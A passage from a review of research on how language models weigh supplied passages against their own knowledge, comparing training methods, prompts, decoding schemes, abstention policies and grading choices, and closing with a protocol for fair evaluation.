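A model that accepts arguments without telling good from bad can't score above 100 when its scores for the two abilities are added. Resist-only training made both small models resist more and accept less, without raising this sum. It made the 70B model worse at both, partly because in some runs the model stopped answering questions. PBT raised the sum for all three models and improved both abilities in the two Llama models. Mistral-7B's resistance more than doubled, while its rate of accepting corrections fell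 by about 6 points, roughly the variation between training runs.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what makes the trained Llama-3.1-8B change its answer. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision about 96% of the time. Once these were taken into account, neither how confident the other speaker sounded nor whether the alternative was correct made a significant difference. PBT had in effect taught the model to compare the two probabilities itself, which Wu and colleagues' correction does from outside the model.

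This strategy suits trivia because the answers don't change, so the model's most probable answer is usually true. It would fail on the marathon question in August, when the model still assigns Kiptum's time a higher probability than Sawe's. PBT's test conversations come from the same procedure as its training data, but the training also carried over to a separate misinformation test, where the 70B model adopted false claims 22.7% of the time, down from 60.8%.

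*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on harder material with a framework called DuET-PD. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the system then argues with it for three turns, pushing the right answer if the model was wrong and a wrong answer if it was right. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy over all questions after each kind of argument. Holistic training uses examples of both kinds, while resist-only training uses only examples with misleading arguments.

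| Method | Knowledge, corrected | Knowledge, misled | Safety, corrected | Safety, misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 99.2% | 1.3% | 92.1% | 4.2% |
| Prompt to be cautious | 99.1% | 2.0% | 96.5% | 13.7% |
| Resist-only training | 45.6% | 34.1% | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| Holistic training | 93.4% | 9.9% | 96.7% | 76.5% |

On the knowledge questions, the untrained model accepted almost any argument. It answered 37.4% correctly before seeing one, so random switching between that answer and the user's can serve as a baseline. After resist-only training, the model scored 34.1% when misled, and random switching with the same accuracy when corrected would score 32.6%. The training did little more than make the model ignore the user most of the time. After holistic training, the model scored 9.9% when misled, against 4.6% for random switching. It had become slightly better at telling correct arguments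 from misleading ones, but its accuracy fell 6 points when the argument was correct.

Results look far better on the safety questions, where holistic training raised both scores. Much of the gain comes from better first answers, as accuracy before any argument rose from 72.0% to 89.0%. Resist-only training raised it just as much, to 90.0%. With equal numbers of correct and misleading arguments, the resist-only model would average 89.8% and the holistic model 86.6%, even though the resist-only model accepted barely 1% of corrections. Refusing corrections hardly lowers its average because its first answers are already right 90% of the time. The holistic model would overtake it if about two thirds of the arguments were correct.

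The rate of accepted corrections is also uncertain for the safety questions. The model with holistic training corrected 70.3% of its initial mistakes, but it made only about 52, compared with 132 for the untrained model. Those 52 questions remained hard after training, so the two models' rates come from different sets of questions.

### A warning for several models at once

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a one-sentence warning under both conditions. They ran debates among three copies of the same model, using Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and gave a false passage to none, some or all of the copies. The questions covered common sense, moral judgement and facts that take several steps to work out. When a model worked alone, a relevant false passage lowered its accuracy by 12 to 43 points, while irrelevant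 text usually lowered it by no more than 6.

They judged debate by a test similar to random switching. For each debate, they took a majority vote of three independent answers from the same model, putting the false passage in as many of the three prompts as there were misinformed participants in the debate. Debate with one misinformed participant never did significantly better than this vote, and on the moral questions it did 7 to 12 points worse. Its apparent resistance came from the two participants who hadn't read the false passage. When two or all three had read it, debate often did better than the vote, by up to 24 points.

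The warning that the supplied information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the participants settled the debate by voting, and up to 28 when they had to reach consensus. Under voting, it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passages were true. Both effects should be measured, but few studies of prompts report both. The gains need careful interpretation because Becker and colleagues used only false passages that two other models had checked for effectiveness. On the moral questions, these did about twice as much damage as the average false passage, which left the warning more to recover.

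The debates used 98 to 183 questions per task, so a drop of a few points could easily go undetected. If the warning lowered scores by 2 points with true passages and raised them by 18 with false ones, it would break even when 90% of passages were true. With a more typical gain of 9 points, it would break even at about 82%, which is below the rough range Google search results suggest for the share of true passages.

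## How do the instructions, the passages and the grading change the result?

The warning that Becker and colleagues tested changed how often models answered correctly. An instruction can also change which answer is correct. If the passage names Kipchoge as the marathon record holder, a user who asks for the record in March should still get Kiptum's time, but a user who asks for the record given in the passage should get Kipchoge's.

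### The same false passage under two instructions

*When Context Misleads*, the paper by Jin, Yang and Chen on intent-guided decoding, tests five models in two modes. (The paper that introduced FakeContext-Bench has the same main title.) In strict mode, the prompt tells the model to answer strictly from the passage. In truth mode, it warns that the passage may be misleading and gives priority to the factually correct answer. The question and passage are the same in both modes. When the passage is false, the passage's answer is graded as correct in strict mode, and the true answer is graded as correct in truth mode.

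Intent-guided decoding is a way of making one model do well in both modes. For each word, it calculates three sets of probabilities: one from the user's prompt, one from a prompt that says to follow the passage, and one from prompts that ask for an answer from memory. It then combines them:

p(final) ∝ p(user) × [p(passage) / p(memory)]^λ

A positive λ pushes the answer towards the passage and a negative one towards memory. When the passage and memory probabilities agree, λ is zero. The size and sign of λ depend on how confident the model is when using each source and on a starting level of trust in the passage, which the researchers set to 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode. Before setting λ, the method checks whether the memory prompts favour the remembered answer by at least three to one. If they do, and the user's prompt doesn't favour the passage's answer, the method normally gives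 the remembered answer directly.

The table shows averages calculated from the paper's results on three question sets with true passages and three with false ones. Each cell gives the figure for the plain prompt, then the figure for intent-guided decoding.

| Model | True passages, truth mode | False passages, truth mode | False passages, strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7 → 82.3 | 17.3 → 65.7 | 81.7 → 86.4 |
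| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.2 → 81.4 | 30.0 → 73.9 | 82.5 → 90.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.7 → 79.7 | 35.6 → 58.8 | 78.4 → 82.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.9 → 69.1 | 13.4 → 42.6 | 79.4 → 81.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.3 → 77.3 | 32.5 → 56.9 | 81.3 → 84.4 |

With the plain prompt, Llama-3-8B is the worst of the five models on false passages in strict mode and the best in truth mode. On average, the five models gave the passage's false answer 80.6% of the time in strict mode and 57.9% of the time in truth mode, so the truth-mode instruction had some effect. But in truth mode they gave the true answer only 25.8% of the time, although they answered between 60% and 82% of the questions correctly without a passage.

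In truth mode, intent-guided decoding lowers each model's accuracy by 2 to 5 points on true passages and raises it by 23 to 48 points on false ones. If those rates held elsewhere, the plain prompt would be more accurate only when more than about 85% to 95% of passages were true, depending on the model. The rough estimate of the share of true passages in Google results was 85% to 97%, so the method isn't clearly an improvement for ordinary web search.

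The gains may also be smaller on a fairer set of questions, because the true and false passages are paired with different questions. Qwen2.5-14B could answer from memory 82% of the questions paired with false passages, but only 45% of those paired with true ones. A question the model can answer from memory is therefore more likely to come with a false passage, which favors a method that relies on confident memories. The paper's overall score, the Intent-Aligned Score, has the same weakness because it averages all six sets, and it fixes the share of true passages at roughly half. The paper acknowledges that stronger settings improve accuracy on false passages and reduce it on true ones, so the published figures show only one point on this trade-off for each mode.

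Wu and colleagues also varied the instruction. ClashEval's main results use a standard prompt based on templates from two popular software libraries. They compared it with a "strict" prompt that demands literal adherence to the passage and a "loose" one that encourages a reasonable judgement in light of it. They plotted how often GPT-4 took the passage's answer against its confidence in its own closed-book answer. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 took the passage's answer less often, and the rate fell more steeply as confidence rose. The steeper fall means that GPT-4 relied more on its confidence, which could improve discrimination, but the plot doesn't show how many answers were right.

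### Training a model to follow the user's choice

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, trained models to use whichever source the user names. They gave a model a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and added either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". The right answer is France with one instruction and England with the other. Their score counts an item only if the model gets both right:

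pair accuracy = items answered correctly under both instructions / all items

The two instructions require different answers, so a model that always follows the passage or always ignores it scores zero. Strict pair scoring therefore works here, unlike with true and false passages. After training, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 scored between 85% and 95%.

Those scores show that the models can use either source on request, but not that they can tell which source is right, because the user has already chosen the source for them. Someone who asks about the marathon record usually doesn't know whether the page is reliable, so they couldn't give the right instruction.

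In each model, Minder and colleagues also found a single direction in one layer's internal activity that encodes whether the model is following the passage or its memory. Shifting the activity along that direction switches the model between the two. They found the direction in a trained model, but it also works in untrained versions and with prompts that don't name a source. Researchers could vary the shift to draw a tradeoff curve without rewording the prompt.

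### When a model may use only the document

Many retrieval systems tell the model to answer only from the documents. *In RAG We Trust?* gave Llama 3.1 8B this instruction and told it to reply "Not enough information" if the context didn't contain the answer. The model answered 77.6% of questions correctly with unaltered retrieved passages, compared with 83.7% with no passages. For example, when asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers from memory but replied "Not enough information" when it had passages.

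The six-point difference is uncertain because the 147 runs in each condition repeat only 37 distinct questions. The model abstained in every run with irrelevant passages, which is clearer evidence that it followed the instruction, even on questions it could otherwise have answered.

If a model is told to answer only from the passage and the passage is false, it can obey only by repeating the falsehood or abstaining. Low accuracy on false passages is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't recognise the error. A test of resistance should let the model use what it knows.

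### The wording around the passage

The wording of the question can matter as much as the instruction. *Memory vs. Context?* gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and varied the wording after the false statement. With the question-and-answer wording, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the remembered capital 95.0% of the time. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of phrasing as 80 points, but its results show 95. The much older GPT-2 models changed by at most about 16 points.

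The effect could be much smaller in a deployed chatbot, because few users would type "Of course" before a question and the paper tested every model on raw text, without the formatting that chat models normally receive. Still, testing only the question-and-answer wording would suggest that Qwen3-14B had no resistance to false context, while testing only "Of course" would suggest the opposite.

Irrelevant text also changes the result. The researchers inserted about 128 tokens (word pieces) on plant cells between the false statement and the question. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters then followed the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. When this text came before the false statement, the rate was only about 41%. In other models the rate fell, by 28 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 39 for one of the Ministral-3 models.

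Like the CK-PLUG results, these results cover only false statements, so they can't show whether a model is good at telling true statements from false ones or just reluctant to accept any statement. Testing several wordings of the prompt would show how much of the difference between two models depends on the wording.

### Edited, generated and naturally wrong passages

How false passages are produced affects how convincing they are. In *Memory vs. Context?*, all 31 models followed a false claim more often when it was presented in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it than when it was presented as a one-line statement. The median increase was 19 points, and the largest was 57.

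Swapping a name or number in a real passage takes less work than writing a new passage, but it can make the passage incoherent. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, automatically replaced correct answers with others of the same type and inspected 200 of the resulting passages, of which 13% were incoherent. In one, the procedure had replaced the Dutch Empire with the Samuel Adams Brewery, so the passage described a conflict between the brewery and the Republic of Indonesia. Removing the incoherent passages raised the rate at which models answered from false context only slightly, from 33.0% to 34.1%.

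The procedure also limited which questions Setiawan could use, because it found a clean replacement for only 40% of the Natural Questions items and 66% of the HotpotQA items. These questions were easier than the rest. With correct passages, the models' accuracy on them was 23 points higher for Natural Questions and 11 points higher for HotpotQA. With false passages, models abstained on 82% of HotpotQA questions, which take several steps to answer, compared with 52% of Natural Questions items. Setiawan suggests that changing one fact in a chain often leaves a visible inconsistency. ConFiQA's edited passages may also contain this kind of cue.

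An attempt to alter a passage may also leave it unchanged. *In RAG We Trust?* used rules that swapped a name, changed a number or inserted a negation. When the number rule was applied to all three retrieved passages, it changed all three only 6% of the time, because most passages had no number to change. Nearly a third of all attempts to alter one or more passages changed nothing. In those cases the model went from a right answer to a wrong one only 0.4% of the time, so counting them as tests with false passages would make the model look more resistant than it was.

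An earlier version of the same study had the opposite fault, because a code error always altered at least one passage, even in what it presented as the clean baseline. The new version includes a control in which the researcher checks that the supposedly altered prompt is identical to the original. In this control, the number of correct answers differed by one run out of 147, compared with 13 in the earlier version.

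The type of edit affects how often a model repeats it. When a rule substituted a name or number, the model's answer contained the false value 15.2% of the time. When the edit inserted a negation, such as a statement that Obama was never the 44th president, the rate was 1.1%. A negation doesn't supply a new answer to repeat, and the scoring program could miss an answer that accepts the negation in other words, so the paper treats 1.1% as a minimum.

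Real mistakes, such as those in Huang and colleagues' Reddit posts, avoid these editing problems, but they are harder to collect in large numbers.

### What to do with an answer of "I don't know"

True-context and false-context accuracy both count a refusal as wrong, even though a model that abstains after reading a false passage has at least avoided repeating the falsehood.

In Setiawan's study, how often the models repeated a falsehood depends on whether abstentions are counted. The study tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 532 questions, each with one false passage and four that didn't contain the answer. Running each model under five abstention policies produced 7,980 responses, of which 2,350 were answers and the rest abstentions. Of the answers, 59.6% repeated the planted falsehood, 36.2% were other errors and 4.3% were correct. As shares of all responses, those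 figures are about 18%, 11% and 1%.

The 4.3% looks worse than it is, because the models could answer only 12.0% of these questions from memory and were instructed to use only the supplied context. Setiawan also counts any answer given under a false passage as a failure, since the benchmark is meant to test whether models detect unreliable context. A model that rejected the passage and answered correctly from memory would therefore fail, although it would pass Huang and colleagues' test.

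Setiawan's policies included the following four:

- **No mention:** the prompt doesn't mention abstaining.
- **Instruction:** the prompt tells the model to abstain if the context doesn't contain enough information.
- **Memory check:** the system also asks the model for an answer from memory. If the model is at least 50% confident in it and it differs from the passage's answer, the system abstains.
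- **Contradiction check:** a separate model decides whether any passage contradicts the confident remembered answer. If one does, the system abstains.

The instruction worked well when the passages lacked the answer, with the models answering at most 1% of the time. When given a false passage, they answered 41.6% of the time, since the passage seemed to contain enough information. The checks reduced this rate to 13.3% and 14.0%, but also made the system abstain on many questions with correct passages.

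The next table ranks the four policies on an equal mix of true and false passages, using three ways of counting an abstention. The scores are estimates from Setiawan's published rates and could be off by several points, partly because some questions with a true passage have no false version.

| Policy | Abstaining is always wrong | Abstaining is right if the passage is false | Abstentions are left out |
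|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Instruction | 24 | 53 | 40 |
| Memory check | 11 | 54 | 46 |
| Contradiction check | 16 | 59 | 45 |

The instruction that doesn't mention abstention scores highest if abstaining always counts as wrong, and lowest under the other two grading rules. The contradiction check scores highest if abstaining counts as correct when the passage is false. If abstentions are left out, the contradiction check and the memory check score about the same, but the memory check answers only a third of the questions that come with true passages. Accuracy on answered questions doesn't reflect this difference, so anyone who reports it should also report how many questions the system answered.

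The memory check would also withhold true updates, such as the report of Sawe's record, whenever the model was confident in its old memory.

Reporting each kind of response separately lets readers apply their own grading rules. *When Context Misleads* partly does this for false passages in truth mode. Intent-guided decoding reduced the share of responses that gave the false answer from 57.9% to 22.5% and raised the share of correct responses from 25.8% to 58.3%. Refusals and other errors together rose only from about 16% to 19%, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers and little came from more refusals.

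### Who marks the answers?

Automatic marking often checks whether the response contains the expected answer. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, a simple search would mark "Madrid, not Paris" as correct because it contains "Paris". *In RAG We Trust?* therefore used a rule that ignores the expected word when it is negated. The paper also found that 57.6% of the answers that contained a planted false value went on to say that the context was insufficient. Researchers need to decide in advance whether such responses count as repeating the falsehood or as abstaining, since they do both.

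A language model can also mark the answers, but the choice of judge can change the conclusion. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to turn short structured facts into sentences. Some facts were true, some were made false by swapping names or dates, and some were about invented people or places. A judge scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the supplied facts.

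When two models graded the same outputs, sentences based on false facts scored lower on average than those based on true facts, by 0.049 with Kimi K3 and by 0.177 with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Kimi's difference is about 1% of the scale. DeepSeek's is more than three times as large, and might have led the researchers to conclude that models often distort facts they don't believe.

They trusted Kimi more because its scores were closer to human ones. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. On 108 outputs that they hadn't used to develop the judge's instructions, Kimi's kappa was 0.711 and DeepSeek's was 0.350. On the 540 outputs that they had used, DeepSeek was within one point of the human score 80.9% of the time, so checking only those outputs could easily have missed its low agreement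 with the human scores.

Even Kimi's small penalty is uncertain. Kimi gave higher scores than the human markers for every kind of input, by 0.35 points on sentences about true facts and 0.16 on those about false facts. The difference of 0.19 is almost four times Kimi's penalty. If it held for all the outputs, people might score sentences about false facts as high as those about true facts, or higher. It may not hold, because the sample that people marked was chosen to include many poor outputs.

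Telling the DeepSeek judge whether the facts were true or false also raised its scores by 0.148 and made them agree less well with the human scores. Kimi's scores shifted about as much as would be expected from running the same judge twice. A judge for a test of context faithfulness doesn't need to know whether a passage is true, so researchers can leave that information out.

The researchers reran the nine models with an instruction to treat the supplied facts as authoritative, and the average score changed by only 0.012. Models seldom corrected the facts they were given. In one exception, the supplied data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout changed the date to the historically correct 1620. The change was an error in this task but would have been a success in a test of resistance to misleading context.

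### A protocol for these choices

Researchers comparing models on both abilities can settle most of these questions before they run the test:

1. **State the user's aim.** Run the same items with an instruction to find the true answer and with an instruction to report what the document says. Mark each against its own answer key, publish both prompts in full, and don't average the two scores. Use the instruction to find the truth for true-context and false-context accuracy.
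2. **Vary the wording.** Use at least three natural phrasings of each question, in the format the deployed model normally receives. Report the range of results as well as the average, and use the same phrasings with true and false passages.
3. **Check the passages.** Give every question both a true and a false passage. Include fluent false passages and naturally wrong ones, especially outdated pages, and report results for each type separately. Confirm that every edit changed the answer, inspect a sample for incoherence, and include an unedited control.
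4. **Separate the responses.** Count correct answers, repetitions of the passage's false answer, other errors and abstentions. Decide beforehand how to classify a response that does two of these things. If a single score is necessary, state what an abstention is worth and show whether a different value would change the ranking.
5. **Test the marking.** Have people mark a sample with equal numbers of true and false passages, without telling them which model wrote each response. Keep part of that sample out of the judge's development. Measure the judge's errors separately for true and false passages, and try a second judge if the difference between two models is small.
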